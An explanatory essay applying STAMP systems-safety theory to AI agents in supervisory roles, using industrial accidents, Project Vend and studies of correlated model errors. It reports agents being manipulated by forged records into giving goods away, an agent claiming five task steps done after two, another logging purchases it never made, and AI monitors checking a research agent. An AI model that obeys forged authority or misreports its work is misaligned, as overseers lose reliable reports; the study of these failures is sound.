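# AI systems in supervisory and managerial layers of safety control structures

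## Safety control structures and what a supervisory controller does

A safety control structure is the set of people, organisations and machines that together keep a hazardous activity within safe limits. In a chemical plant it runs from the legislature that passes safety law, through the regulator and the company's management, down to the operator at the control panel and the software that opens the valves. Engineers diagram these structures to find out how harm could occur, or how it did. Software was first used mostly at the bottom, to control valves, brakes and engines. AI systems are now also used at higher levels. Some assign tasks to other AI agents (programs that carry out multi-step work on their own), some schedule or pace human workers, and others draft rules or check whether people have complied with them. Such systems can contribute to an accident without operating any machine,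 and the theory behind safety control structures explains how.

### Accidents in which no part fails

The theory is called STAMP (Systems-Theoretic Accident Model and Processes). Nancy Leveson, an engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, proposed it in 2004 in *A New Accident Model for Engineering Safer Systems* as an alternative to the older practice of explaining an accident as a chain of failures. *STPA Handbook* (Leveson and Thomas, 2018) illustrates that practice with a tank in which moisture corrodes and weakens the metal until the tank bursts under pressure and its fragments injure someone. An engineer who thinks this way will look for better steel or a barrier between one event and the next. That works for many tanks, but it helps little when an accident happens even though every part worked as intended.

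Leveson's main example is a chemical reactor in England, where a computer controlled the flow of catalyst into the reactor and the flow of cooling water to its condenser. The programmers had been told that if a fault occurred, the computer should leave every control as it was and sound an alarm. The computer did this when a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox. By coincidence, catalyst had already entered the reactor, but the flow of cooling water had only begun to increase, and it stayed at that low rate. The reactor overheated, the relief valve lifted and the contents were released into the atmosphere. Every component, including the software, had met its specification, so more reliable components would not have prevented the accident. The design lacked a rule that the water valve must open before the catalyst valve. STAMP calls such a rule a safety constraint, a limit on behaviour that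 must hold to avoid losses.

*Engineering a Safer World* (Leveson, 2011) argues that safety is an emergent property, meaning that it belongs to a whole system and not to any part alone. An engineer can measure a valve's reliability on a test bench, but can't tell whether the valve is safe without knowing what plant it is in. Similarly, a gun is as reliable in a crowded shopping mall as in an empty desert, but less safe. On this view, an accident results from inadequate enforcement of the constraints on how the parts behave together.

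The definition is broad enough that an analyst can name an unenforced constraint after almost any accident, so no single accident could refute STAMP. Leveson and Thomas themselves describe STAMP as a set of assumptions about how accidents occur. Its value has to come from what people find when they use it.

### One control loop

In STAMP, a controller is whatever enforces a constraint. A thermostat is a simple example. A sensor measures the room's temperature, and the thermostat compares the reading with the set temperature. If the room is too cold, the thermostat issues a control action that switches on the heater. The sensor keeps measuring as the room warms, and the thermostat switches the heater off once the room reaches the set temperature. STAMP models a whole industry as loops like this one.

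Leveson takes from the cyberneticist W. Ross Ashby, who wrote in 1956, four conditions for controlling anything:

- The controller has a goal. In STAMP, the goal is the set of safety constraints that this controller must enforce.
- The controller can act on the process, through a heater, a valve or an order to somebody else.
- The controller has a model of the process.
- The controller can observe the state of the process, through sensors, reports or its own eyes.

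The third item is the process model, which figures in many accidents. It contains how the variables should relate to one another, their current values, and how the process can move from one state to another. A thermostat's model is a couple of numbers, a person's is a mental picture, and the one used in air traffic control is very large. Feedback keeps the model up to date. When feedback is wrong, late or missing, a controller can issue a command that fits the modelled situation but is dangerous in the real one. The Mars Polar Lander was lost this way. Engineers expected its landing legs to produce false sensor signals as they unfolded, but nobody included this in the software's requirements. The software registered the signals as a touchdown and shut off the descent engines 40 metres above the surface.

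### Loops stacked into levels

The process a controller governs may itself be a controller. An operations manager governs operators, who govern a control computer, which governs a reactor. The company's executives are above the manager, regulatory agencies are above the executives (with courts, insurers, unions and trade associations at roughly the same level), and the legislature is at the top. Leveson draws one hierarchy for the operation of a system and another for its development. The two are linked because, for example, an aircraft maker has to tell airlines what assumptions its safety analysis rests on.

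Two channels join each level to the next. The downward channel carries constraints, which start as statutes and become regulations, company policy, work instructions and finally commands to a machine. The upward channel carries feedback on how well the constraints are holding: sensor readings, work logs, incident reports, audits, hearings and, when the controls fail, accidents. Leveson cites the systems theory principle that "no control system will perform better than its measuring channel". The levels also operate at different speeds, which causes further problems. A standard, for example, can take years to change.

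In the 2004 paper, control at any level can be inadequate because a constraint is missing, because the level above communicated a constraint badly, or because the level below did not enforce it correctly. Leveson's 2011 book adds poor feedback and gives the example of an operations manager who may issue unsafe work instructions, or sound ones that the operators ignore, and who will not learn of either problem without a feedback channel.

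The process model a controller needs depends on its level in the control structure. In Leveson's account, a refinery manager needs to know the state of maintenance on the safety equipment, how well trained the workforce is, and how far people follow the safety rules. The head of the oil company needs a broader and much less detailed picture of all its sites. Almost all of this information comes from what people write down and choose to pass on, rather than from sensors, and an AI system at these levels would depend on the same material.

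### Supervisory control actions, and advice

Opening a valve is a physical control action. Controllers higher in the control structure instruct, allocate, approve, forbid and write rules, and their decisions take physical effect only through another controller. A supervisory AI controller is an AI system whose outputs are instructions, allocations, approvals or rules for other controllers.

Ordinary software has issued supervisory actions for years. Engineers at Google describe one case in an article for USENIX, an association of computing professionals. A program called a quota rightsizer monitored how much computing capacity each internal service used, and cut the quota of any service that consistently used less than its share. In 2021 it received a usage figure for a critical service that was far too low, and calculated a new quota from it, as designed. The system delayed the cut for several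 weeks so that someone could intervene, but it notified no one, so nobody knew there was a cut to stop. The cut then took effect and caused a significant outage. Google's engineers had put much work into the algorithm that adjusted quotas but understood the path that supplied its data less well, a pattern they report finding repeatedly.

Leveson argues that software can be critical to safety even if it only advises a person who makes the decision. A decision aid controls the process indirectly by influencing the commands that the person gives. Like any other controller, it needs a model of the process, and errors in that model can lead to accidents. TCAS, the collision-avoidance system on airliners, advises pilots how to keep clear of other aircraft, and Leveson describes the pilot as its primary actuator. In 2002, two aircraft collided over southern Germany after TCAS and the air traffic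 controller on the ground gave conflicting advice. One pilot followed TCAS and the other followed the controller. The aircraft would have missed each other if both pilots had followed TCAS or both had followed the controller.

The argument proves that an adviser belongs inside the loop, but not that it is in charge, because a pilot can ignore TCAS. How much control the software has depends on what the human can see and do without it. Leveson's diagram of a person supervising an automated controller includes dotted lines for information about the process that does not pass through the computer and for ways of acting on the process that bypass it. These connections let the person check the software's advice. Without them, the person can do little more than approve it, including any errors.

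Drafting tools and compliance checkers count as part of a safety control structure. A language model that drafts a maintenance procedure or a regulation helps write the instructions that pass down the structure. If the draft leaves out a constraint and the human reviewer does not notice, the constraint is missing for everyone below. A compliance checker sends feedback up the structure, and its results inform what a manager or regulator believes about the people they oversee. If the checker also triggers a penalty or stoppage by itself, it issues control actions too.

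### A chemical plant, level by level

In 2014 a reactor exploded at Shell's chemical plant at Moerdijk in the Netherlands. Leveson analysed the accident in *CAST Analysis of the Shell Moerdijk Accident*, for an exercise led by the European Union's Major Accident Hazards Bureau in 2016 and 2017, and again in *A powerful new approach to loss prevention* (2026). Staff were restarting the plant after a short stop to replace catalyst pellets. As part of the procedure, they warmed the reactors with ethylbenzene, a liquid that everyone believed could not react with the pellets. It did react, and gas built up. An automatic protection system closed the route to the flare to keep liquid out, which also trapped the gas. The protection devices all worked as designed, but the pressure rose too fast for the relief devices and the reactor blew apart. The pressure wave and burning pellets hit two people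 working opposite the unit.

At the physical level, the reactor had too few temperature sensors to detect the hotspots that formed. The automated control system, one level up, was set up for normal operation. It gave the operators little or no help during a restart and did not stop the process when temperature and pressure reached unsafe levels. The operators added heat when there was already too much. They had no training in startups and no display of how fast the temperature was rising, and they thought the alarms and pressure swings were normal. Their work instructions were also wrong and incomplete. Operators without the necessary experience had written them, and operations management had not had safety engineers review them. Management also assigned people to the restart who lacked the qualifications required by the site's own safety report.

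Tests had once shown the belief about ethylbenzene to be true. The catalyst's composition then changed over the years, but nobody repeated the tests, even though similar incidents had occurred at other Shell installations. At the level above the company, Dutch regulators left companies running hazardous sites to identify their own shortcomings, partly because the regulators lacked resources. Annual inspections confirmed that the right documents existed, with a few spot checks on whether anyone used them. As a result, designers and operators had the same false belief in their process models, and no upward channel carried the information that would have corrected it.

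If a plant like this gave the shift manager's job to an AI agent, the agent would assign operators to tasks, issue the startup instructions, approve departures from them and write the shift report. The control loops around the job would change, but the reactor, the valves and the control computer would stay the same.

Leveson recounts how operators who stood beside their machines could hear and feel trouble, and lost this when control moved to a distant panel. Designers then had to decide in advance what an operator would need to know. Leveson extends the argument to organisations, and it closely fits an AI agent that manages operators. A human manager can walk across the floor and notice that an operator looks unsure. The agent has only the logs, readings and messages that someone thought to connect, and at Moerdijk the readings did not show the hotspots. The operators also need a new mental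 model, because they have to judge when the agent has given an instruction without information it needed.

In the loop above, the plant manager now supervises software and needs a mental model of how it behaves. Leveson attaches responsibility, authority and accountability to every management controller. The company can give the agent authority to assign staff, but a person still has to answer for the assignments and may see them only in the agent's own report. The regulator's loop may also weaken, because such an agent is good at producing documents, and an inspector who mainly checks for documents would probably find them in excellent order.

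Some changes could be improvements. For example, an agent might search the company's incident records before every startup and find the earlier problems with the catalyst, which the people at Moerdijk either did not know about or did not take into account. The agent could find them only if someone had recorded them where it could search, and Leveson leaves open whether anyone had.

System-Theoretic Process Analysis (STPA), which Leveson and Thomas set out in four steps, is a method for doing this kind of exercise thoroughly. First, analysts name the losses they want to prevent and the hazards, which are system states that lead to a loss under worst-case conditions. Second, they draw the control structure. Third, they ask whether each control action could be unsafe because it is absent when needed, present when harmful, badly timed, stopped too soon, or continued too long. Fourth, they work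 out what could cause each of those cases, such as false feedback to the agent that assigns the operators. The best comparison that Leveson knows of in the process industry comes from a fertiliser plant, where an expert team using HAZOP, the industry's usual method, recommended 436 actions but missed a design flaw that later contributed to a hydrogen fire. An STPA team less than half the size, equally unaware of the fire, found the flaw in less than half the time. This comparison covers only one plant and one fire, and Leveson says that such comparisons are only beginning. Researchers have recently applied STPA to advanced AI. *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* (2025) counts agents built on language models among the possible controllers, along with people, teams and ordinary programs. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* (2026) derives the constraint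 that safeguards must always match what a deployed model can actually do. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control* (2025) extends the lesson of the English reactor to AI systems, which may become hazardous even when each AI in them operates exactly as its developers trained it.

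## What STAMP predicts when a high-level controller is wrong

An AI agent in the shift manager's job at Moerdijk could be wrong in two ways. It could have a bad goal, such as restarting the plant as fast as possible, or a good goal and a false process model, such as the belief that ethylbenzene cannot react with the catalyst. In either case, the outcome would depend on the operators who received the agent's instructions, what they reported back, and how long the mistake went unnoticed. STAMP has implications for all three factors, but Leveson does not list them. The six predictions below are therefore inferences from the theory, numbered so that each can be tested against cases.

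### Six predictions

1. A flaw in a high controller's goal or process model affects everything beneath it, because the levels below take their own goals from its instructions. Kroll, Smart and colleagues (2026), in *Unsafe at any AUC*, give the example of a machine-learning model that allocated care to high-risk patients in the United States. Its developers used the cost of a patient's care as a measure of how ill the patient was. Black patients spend far less on care than other patients with equivalent conditions, so the model systematically underestimated their needs, even though the developers had worried about bias. A doctor with the same misconception would have misjudged only that doctor's own patients.

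2. The harm comes through lower controllers that obey correctly. A bad instruction does most damage when everybody carries it out well. In 1994 two American F-15 fighters shot down two American Black Hawk helicopters over northern Iraq. The F-15 pilots had a list of aircraft types that could not receive their new jam-resistant radio, and orders to switch to an older mode for those types. Leveson notes that the list omitted the Black Hawks, which had only the old radios. The pilots followed the list, and the helicopters could not hear them.

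3. The high controller learns late, and from condensed reports. Even close to the process, good information can be slow. In Leveson's example of a public water supply, operators can measure leftover chlorine quickly, but an analysis of water samples is more accurate and takes longer. Each further level adds its own delay and usually its own summary, which leaves out some of what the level below knew.

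4. The high controller's constraints may be missing, ambiguous or unenforced. A constraint is often missing because nobody has the job of enforcing it. An American rocket carrying a Milstar military satellite was lost because of a typing error in the data loaded into its computer. Each group involved in testing assumed that another group had tested the software with the real data, and the manager they had in common was several levels above them.

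5. Correction needs a channel that does not pass through the flawed controller. A controller interprets feedback with the same model that is at fault, and it often decides what to measure and what to pass upward. In several major accidents, including Three Mile Island, operators commanded a valve and received a signal that it had moved when it had not. The signal showed only that power had reached the valve. A manager who checks whether staff have received an instruction, and not what the instruction did, has the same problem. Leveson's diagram of a regulated industry accordingly lists whistleblowers, along with official reports, among a regulator's sources of information.

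6. Control degrades when levels stop differing in speed. A higher level normally changes its instructions slowly enough for the level below to settle and for the results to come back. If the higher level changes them faster than that, it acts on information about the instruction before last. If the lower level speeds up instead, it can do a great deal of damage between two reviews. Leveson describes a common way to cope with such lags, which is to delegate decisions to lower levels that get their information sooner.

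### Reach, rate and feedback lag

A constructed example gives a sense of the quantities. One manager directs 10 supervisors, each supervisor directs 10 workers, and every worker does 20 tasks a day. Suppose that one worker misunderstands a step and gets it wrong on every task until a supervisor notices a day later. The error has touched 20 tasks. Now suppose that the manager puts the same error into the instructions for all 100 workers and learns of it after 30 days. It has touched 100 × 20 × 30 = 60,000 tasks. In general:

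exposure = reach × rate × feedback lag

Reach is the number of people, agents or processes that a controller's instructions govern. Rate is the number of tasks each of them does per day, and feedback lag is the number of days before the controller learns of the harm. The manager's error has 3,000 times the exposure of the worker's because its reach is 100 times greater and its feedback lag is 30 times longer.

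This formula is not part of STAMP, and it measures exposure rather than harm. If the error matters in only one task out of a hundred, 600 tasks go wrong. The formula also excludes the 2,000 tasks done each day after the manager learns of the error and before the new instructions arrive.

Software can change every term. If an AI manager took over ten such groups, its reach would be 1,000 workers, and it would have to learn of its errors within three days to keep the exposure at 60,000. If the manager instead directed 100 AI agents that each did 2,000 tasks a day, the lag would have to fall to about seven hours.

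### Bhopal

Leveson's account of the Bhopal disaster describes a human hierarchy whose most important decisions were made far from the plant and years before the accident. In December 1984, a Union Carbide chemical plant in Bhopal, India, released a cloud of methyl isocyanate (MIC), a toxic chemical that heats up violently in contact with water. By conservative estimates, the release killed 2,000 people and permanently disabled 10,000. The company and the Indian government both blamed a worker who had washed out pipes without the safety disk in place that should have kept water away from the MIC tank.

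Demand for MIC had dropped sharply after 1981, and the plant was running at less than half capacity. Union Carbide pressed its Indian management to reduce losses but did not specify how. Management halved the maintenance and operating staff and stopped replacing workers who missed a shift. It also eliminated the second-shift supervisor, who should have overseen the pipe washing. The maintenance department was supposed to insert the disk, but the maintenance sheet did not mention it and the person responsible had not turned up. The worker who washed the pipes reportedly knew that the valves leaked, but said that checking the isolation was not his job.

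The operating manual required any MIC in the system to be refrigerated to 5°C or below. The plant turned the refrigeration off to save money, and the MIC usually stood at nearly 20°C. Because this would have set off the high-temperature alarm, plant management raised the alarm's threshold from 11°C to 20°C, and staff stopped logging the tank temperatures. The scrubber and the flare tower, which should have neutralised or burned escaping gas, were out of service and would have been too small for a release of this size. The water curtain meant to knock down the gas reached only 40 to 50 feet, while the gas left the stack at 108 feet.

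In *A system-theoretic, control-inspired view and approach to process safety*, Leveson and Stephanopoulos (2014) point out that the failures of these protections at Bhopal were far from independent. Financial and other pressures led to less maintenance and less qualified staff, and led managers to switch some of the devices off. If five devices are each out of service one day in ten for unrelated reasons, all five are out together on one day in 100,000, so an engineer who assumed independence would have thought the accident almost impossible. The first prediction is most dangerous in cases like this, where a flaw at the top can remove several barriers at once, including the ones meant to back each other up.

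The second prediction fits less well. When managers turned off the refrigeration, they complied with the demand to save money but violated the operating manual. People in the middle of a hierarchy often receive conflicting instructions, and whether they "obeyed" then depends on which instruction the analyst considers.

Top management said that the cuts removed only wasteful spending and did not affect safety overall. By 1982 the parent company had given up direct supervision of safety at the plant, so it had little chance of finding out otherwise. There was a separate channel, a Union Carbide team that audited the plant two years before the accident and reported leaking valves, bad pressure gauges and filter cleaning without the safety disk, but nobody made sure that the plant fixed these problems. A year before the accident, the chemical engineer who managed the MIC plant resigned over falling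 safety standards, also without effect. The fifth prediction therefore describes at most a necessary condition, because information that bypasses the flawed controller is of little use unless someone with the authority to act receives it and acts on it.

This explanation was made in hindsight, and even the trigger is uncertain. The Loss Prevention Bulletin (2014) describes theories involving water from the washing, sabotage, and contaminants that gradually entered the tank over many weeks. Leveson thinks the trigger hardly matters, because with the plant in that state some other slight error would have caused a disaster. A similar but much less harmful leak the year before supports her view. But nobody can test it by rerunning history, and we can't tell from one disaster how many other plants cut costs as deeply without having one.

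### Repair from below and correction from above

Workers sometimes correct a manager's errors instead of carrying them out. Leveson (2004), in *Model-Based Analysis of Socio-Technical Risk*, writes that people almost never follow written procedures exactly, even in nuclear power plants, and that their departures are often sensible given the workload and the time available. Workers sometimes put pressure on management without striking by following every rule to the letter, which can bring work to a halt. Organisations evidently rely on people to correct the instructions they are given. If nine out of ten workers in the constructed example noticed the manager's error and worked around it, the exposure would fall from 60,000 tasks to 6,000, which is still 300 times the exposure from one worker's error.

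Quiet repairs hide the evidence that the manager needs. One worker who reports the error on the first day, to a manager who acts at once, limits the exposure to 2,000 tasks and so does more good than 90 who fix it silently. Repairs can also conflict. Leveson describes decisions that are each reasonable where they are made but unsafe in combination, because no one person can see what the other departments are doing. The second prediction should hold best where lower controllers cannot refuse or repair an order, as with most ordinary software, or where they risk a penalty for doing so. How often AI subagents would refuse can't be derived from STAMP alone and has to be observed.

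A second objection is that a high-level controller's corrections also reach everything below it. In June 1972 a cargo door opened in flight on a DC-10 airliner near Windsor, Ontario. The aircraft lost part of its passenger floor and the control cables that ran through it, but an exceptionally skilled pilot landed it. McDonnell Douglas, the manufacturer, blamed the baggage handler who had closed the door, and looked only for a way to stop handlers from forcing it. Almost two years later the same thing happened to a full DC-10 near Paris, and 346 people died. The US aviation regulator then ordered modifications to every DC-10, which eliminated the hazard that the manufacturer's wrong diagnosis had left in the whole fleet.

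Whether a decision is riskier at the top depends on how often each level errs. If every worker in the example makes one error, together they expose 100 × 20 = 2,000 tasks, while one error by the manager exposes 60,000. The totals are equal when the manager makes one error for every 30 that a typical worker makes. This ratio doesn't depend on the size of the workforce, because a larger workforce also makes more errors of its own. It depends only on the difference in lag, 30 days against one. An AI manager that erred rarely and learned quickly could therefore reduce the total number of exposed tasks. But each of its errors would still cause many faults at once, and an organisation that copes with scattered faults every day may not cope with the same fault in 60,000 tasks.

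### Does the theory predict, or only redescribe?

STAMP is qualitative, so an analyst can use it to show that a manager's false belief is dangerous, but not to estimate how likely an accident is. The results can also depend on the analyst. *Exploring Systems-Thinking Approaches to Loss of Control Risk* acknowledges that others could plausibly draw a different control structure from the same sources and find different hazards. The list of causes can also grow long, and investigators of the Black Hawk shootdown identified 130 factors. Leveson sees this as a strength, because knowing more about an accident makes it easier to find ways to prevent the next one. A sceptic could take it as another sign that no single accident could refute STAMP.

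Of the six predictions, the fourth is the most open to this complaint, because it comes closest to STAMP's own definition of an accident. Only a loss that occurred despite a clear, complete and enforced set of constraints would count against it. The first is nearly true by definition, and has content only because a flaw at the top could in practice stay local, for instance if most of the people below ignored it.

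The others take more risk:

- The second fails if the harm came from people who disobeyed sound orders.
- The third fails if the high controller had prompt and detailed knowledge of what was going wrong.
- The fifth fails if the flawed controller found its own error in its own reports and corrected it.
- The sixth fails if control works just as well when both levels run at the same speed.

Studies that compare STPA with other methods mostly test whether it finds more hazards, which is a different question. In the 2004 report, Leveson applied STPA to TCAS II, a collision-avoidance system for airliners, and compared the result with a high-quality fault tree that the research organisation MITRE had made for the US aviation regulator. A fault tree starts from an accident and works backwards through the combinations of failures that could produce it. Leveson judged the STPA analysis more comprehensive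 and complete, though STPA is her own method.

*Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* cites a pilot study at Google in which two engineers, working part-time for five months, found defects. According to the study, finding them earlier "would likely have prevented at least 4 major incidents". That is impressive for the effort, but it is an estimate of what would have happened, and one of the study's two authors was Thomas, who wrote the STPA handbook with Leveson. *Using STPA to Inform Developmental Product Testing* (Montes, 2016), a doctoral thesis that Leveson supervised, compared STPA with the US Air Force's usual safety planning for a product test. Montes favours STPA but thinks it needs more guidance on how people contribute to accidents, and extends it to cover the social and organisational influences on them. This gap matters particularly at management levels, where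 all the controllers were people until recently.

The comparison at the fertiliser plant agrees with these studies, but controlled tests came late. *A controlled experiment for the empirical evaluation of safety analysis techniques* (2016) compared STPA with fault trees and with failure mode and effects analysis, which examines how each part of a system can fail. According to the paper, no earlier controlled experiment was known to have compared how well the three identify software safety requirements.

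There is little research on whether analysts who use STAMP agree with one another. Filho, Jun and Waterson (2018), in *Four studies, two methods, one accident*, examined four analyses of the South Korean Sewol ferry accident and remarked that researchers rarely assess the reliability and validity of such methods. Two later papers responded to this shortage. *Are accident analysis methods fit for purpose?* (2021) tested validity, and *Testing the reliability of accident analysis methods* (2024) checked whether analysts agreed with each other and with their own earlier work. None of these studies bears directly on the six predictions, because an STPA team may find more hazards than teams using other methods and still be wrong about how a high-level controller's errors affect the levels below it.

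Kroll and colleagues criticise AI developers for audits and documentation that have become rituals, which people perform without considering how they lead to safe outcomes. An organisation could make the same mistake with STPA, and a completed analysis with hundreds of numbered hazards would look very reassuring.

### How far up the hierarchy STAMP work on AI has gone

Most of this work treats AI as something to be controlled. *STAMP/STPA Informed Characterization of Factors Leading to Loss of Control*, from December 2025, analyses a basic arrangement in which a human controller governs a process that contains AI. It sketches the organisational and regulatory layers above that controller but leaves them out of scope, except for the possibility that safety constraints from those layers are absent or too vague to apply, for instance because AI develops faster than regulation. It also excludes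 AI systems that act as controllers, AI that assists a human controller, and interactions between AI agents. These exclusions rule out almost every supervisory AI controller. The paper does offer some support for the sixth prediction, because it anticipates that control actions at the wrong time, or of the wrong duration, could be particularly hard to overcome when humans and AI work at different speeds.

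Simon Mylius's *Systematic Hazard Analysis for Frontier AI using STPA* examines one AI agent that runs research experiments inside an AI company and might leak the company's secrets. The analysis covers only the period when the agent is in use and sets the system boundary at the company. Some of the controllers are themselves AI models. A less capable model that the company trusts checks the agent's work, and another instance of that trusted model can rewrite suspicious code. In one unsafe case, a human audit wrongly finds malicious work trustworthy. The analysis therefore includes AI in a checking role and false feedback to a controller, but it centers on one agent, and the highest controllers are the company's technical teams. The June 2026 study of AI coding agents also sets its boundary at the company, although it finds that lax policies would weaken several safeguards at once.

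*Safe Systems with Unsafe Agents* (Bellay, Balint and colleagues, 2025) draws on STAMP and research into human error, and concentrates on the agent and its interfaces with the surrounding system. It describes an agent that carried out only the first and last steps of a five-step task but reported completing all five. It also recommends that an overloaded agent hand parts of its work to specialised agents, which would report back to a coordinating agent. The coordinating agent is then a manager that depends on reports from agents prone to this kind of error, but the paper does not analyse what happens when the coordinating agent believes a false report.

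## Project Vend, where one AI agent managed another

In Project Vend, a small shop in an office lunchroom had an AI manager that relied on reports from an AI worker. Anthropic, which develops the Claude language models, ran the experiment with Andon Labs, which evaluates the safety of AI systems. Little besides money was at stake, but Anthropic counted the manager's approvals and refusals.

### A shop with two levels

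In the first phase, in spring 2025, a single agent called Claudius ran the shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. Claudius, an instance of Claude Sonnet 3.7, searched the web for products, set prices, kept notes and dealt with customers over Slack, a workplace chat application. Anthropic reports that the customers, who were its own employees, talked Claudius into giving them discount codes and free items, and that it sold them tungsten cubes for less than it had paid. Lewis-Kraus reports in *What Is Claude?* that selling cubes cheaply cut Claudius's net worth by 17% on one day in April.

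Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025) describes the second phase, which used Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Claudius gained a customer database, a web browser, an inventory system that always showed what each item had cost, and a way to collect payment before ordering. Anthropic and Andon Labs also added two agents, Seymour Cash as chief executive and Clothius to design and order merchandise.

In STAMP's terms, Claudius controlled the shop and Cash controlled Claudius. Cash set targets, such as selling 100 items in a week or making no sale at a loss, and ruled on requests from Claudius. In one message, Cash required Claudius to get its approval for every financial decision and forbade any price with a margin under 50%. Cash got feedback from the reports Claudius had to make in a Slack channel for the two agents. They also negotiated with each other over the price to offer a customer, according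 to CBS News' *Why Anthropic's AI Claude tried to contact the FBI in a test*.

People still did the physical work and kept some control. Andon Labs' *Safety Report August 2025* (2025) states that the company's staff restocked the machines and could help with orders when an agent asked, for a fee. Claudius could not pay suppliers itself, so a human had to review each purchase.

### Fewer discounts, more refunds

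After Cash arrived, the number of discounts fell by about 80% and the number of free items by half. Cash refused over a hundred of Claudius's requests to treat a customer leniently, but granted about eight times as many. Refunds tripled and store credits doubled. Anthropic points out that a refund or store credit loses all the revenue from a sale, while a discount loses only part of it.

The shop needed to stop giving money away, but the constraint that worked applied only to discounts and, to a lesser extent, gifts. Anthropic reports how the number of discounts and refunds changed, but not the sums involved, so its figures don't show whether the shop came out ahead. Suppose that the average discount and the average refund stayed the same size, leaving aside gifts and store credits. If discounts had cost the shop $100 a week, the reduction saved $80. If refunds had cost $40 a week, tripling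 them added $80 and cancelled the saving. If refunds had cost more than that, the shop was worse off than before, despite the large fall in discounts.

This supports the fourth prediction, that a high controller's constraints may be missing or unenforced. An STPA analyst would list every action that could make the agents give up revenue and check what limited each one. A limit on the total revenue given up would have been harder to get around than a limit on discounts.

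The ratio of eight approvals to one refusal is weaker evidence of lenient management than it looks. Some of the requests were presumably reasonable, such as a refund for something that never arrived, and a good human manager also approves most of what a competent employee asks for. Anthropic does not say how many approvals were mistakes. Its overall judgement is still unfavourable, and it suggests that the business may have started to make money in spite of its chief executive.

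The third prediction, that a high-level controller learns of events late and from condensed reports, does not explain these approvals. Claudius requested approval before it acted, so Cash could have stopped each concession, but it approved most of them.

### What made the shop profitable

The shop's weekly results went from heavy losses in April and May to steady profits from October, according to The Decoder's *Anthropic's AI store makes money while debating eternal transcendence*. Anthropic attributes much of the improvement to procedures. In the first phase, Claudius had answered requests for new products with a low price and an optimistic delivery date. In the second, its instructions required it to check both with its research tools first. Prices and delivery times increased but became realistic. Anthropic describes this as rediscovering bureaucracy, because procedures and checklists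 preserve what an organisation has learned from earlier mistakes.

Anthropic also thinks Clothius succeeded partly because its job was clearly separate from Claudius's, which let Claudius concentrate on food and drink. Clothius's best seller, a stress ball, made a margin of over 40%. Hats with the shop's brand lost about 50% each, and Anthropic isn't sure why they were priced so low. Cash's rule about margins should have prevented those sales, if it was in force at the time.

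Adding Cash as a manager, by contrast, "wasn't much help, and might even have been a hindrance". Cash and Claudius sometimes chatted all night about "eternal transcendence" until Anthropic wrote firmer instructions. The procedures probably worked better because they gave Claudius new information, such as a supplier's actual price, before it made an offer, while Cash mostly gave a second opinion.

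Anthropic changed the models, tools and instructions during Project Vend, which it calls a free-form experiment. Its employees also grew tired of pressing Claudius for deals. Any of these changes could have reduced discounts without Cash, so the 80% fall is at best an upper limit on the manager's effect.

### False authority

In November 2025, Anthropic let journalists at the Wall Street Journal try the system for three weeks. The Journal's Joanna Stern described the trial in an account carried by the Greek newspaper To Vima. At first Claudius worked alone, running on the older Sonnet 3.7, and served nearly 70 journalists. One of them invented a company rule to persuade it to stop charging, and it was soon more than $1,000 in debt.

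After a week, Anthropic switched to Sonnet 4.5 and added Cash. For a while Claudius refused to cut prices. Then a reporter gave it forged company records in which the board suspended Cash's power of approval and stopped all for-profit sales. Claudius relayed these claims to Cash, which accepted them after the two discussed them, and everything in the machine became free again.

Anthropic and Andon Labs suggested that Claudius had lost track of its goals because its context window, the amount of text a model can take into account at once, had filled up. That may be right, but the control structure was also flawed, because Cash learned of the forged decision from Claudius, the agent it was supposed to check, and then consulted Claudius about it.

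At Anthropic, too, an employee claimed without evidence that a whole department had voted for a certain name for the chief executive. Claudius then announced that another employee had been elected to the job, and the people running the project had to restore Cash as chief executive. On another occasion, a customer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed immediately. Both agents were ready to agree until a second employee told them that a 1958 US law forbids such contracts. In both cases, someone other than the two agents corrected the mistake, which fits the fifth prediction. However, these customers were trying to fool the system, and most shops face fewer such attempts.

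Newer agents seem harder to fool. *Anthropic's office launched an AI-run vending machine* (Lichtenberg, June 2026) describes a later Andon Labs agent that rejected a forged letter on hotel letterhead. When it received too many requests at once, the same agent recorded purchases it had not made. Lukas Petersson, a co-founder of Andon Labs, thinks humans could hardly run the vending business much better now. The company has since moved to larger shops with human staff.

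### Why a copy makes a weak supervisor

Cash had many of the same blind spots as Claudius, which Anthropic attributes to their shared underlying model. Suppose that Claudius wrongly favours a concession in ten cases out of a hundred, and that Cash independently fails to catch one in ten of these errors. One bad concession then gets through. If Cash instead goes wrong in exactly the same cases as Claudius, all ten get through, and the second agent adds cost without preventing any of them.

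Even different models make the same mistakes more often than chance would predict. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) compared the answers of 71 models to 14,042 multiple-choice questions. When two models both answered incorrectly, they chose the same wrong answer 60% of the time on average, compared with the 33% expected if they had picked wrong answers at random. In a second set of 349 models and 12,032 questions, the figures were 42% and 13%. The researchers found a similar pattern when 20 models rated how well résumés fitted job descriptions.

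Errors were more correlated among models from the same company in both sets of questions, and among more accurate models in all three datasets. Kim and colleagues also used some models to grade others. The graders overrated models less accurate than themselves, because they accepted wrong answers they would also have given. Some of the agreement may come from tempting wrong answers, and answering multiple-choice questions is very different from managing a shop.

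More recent work measures copies of a single model directly. Beaumaster and Schrater (2026), in *Smart Alone, Blind Together*, used Hanabi, a cooperative card game in which players give one another hints. Each player secretly followed one of two conventions for what a hint meant. Language models read the opening rounds of 250 games and inferred which convention each player was using. The researchers then checked how often three copies of a model all misjudged the same player, counting players about whom the models had some evidence:

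| Model | One copy wrong | All three wrong | All three wrong if independent |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4-mini | 32% | 16% | 3.4% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 11% | 9% | 0.15% |

Opus 5.5 made about a third as many errors as GPT-5.4-mini, but its copies shared nearly all of the errors it did make. Beaumaster and Schrater express this as an effective number of observers, the number of independent copies that would all fail together as rarely as the actual copies did. For Opus 5.5 it is ln(0.090) / ln(0.115) ≈ 1.11, so the second and third copies together added the equivalent of about a ninth of an independent observer. At the highest reasoning effort, Opus 5.5 wrote 13 times as much text per answer, but its effective number of observers barely changed.

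Much of this comes from cases that are hard for everyone, including a supervisor from another company. A mixed team of four Claude models failed together somewhat less often, in 7.5% of cases, even though the models were less accurate on average than Opus 5.5. Human errors aren't independent either. In a forecasting tournament, three people were all wrong 2.7 times as often as independent forecasters of the same accuracy would have been.

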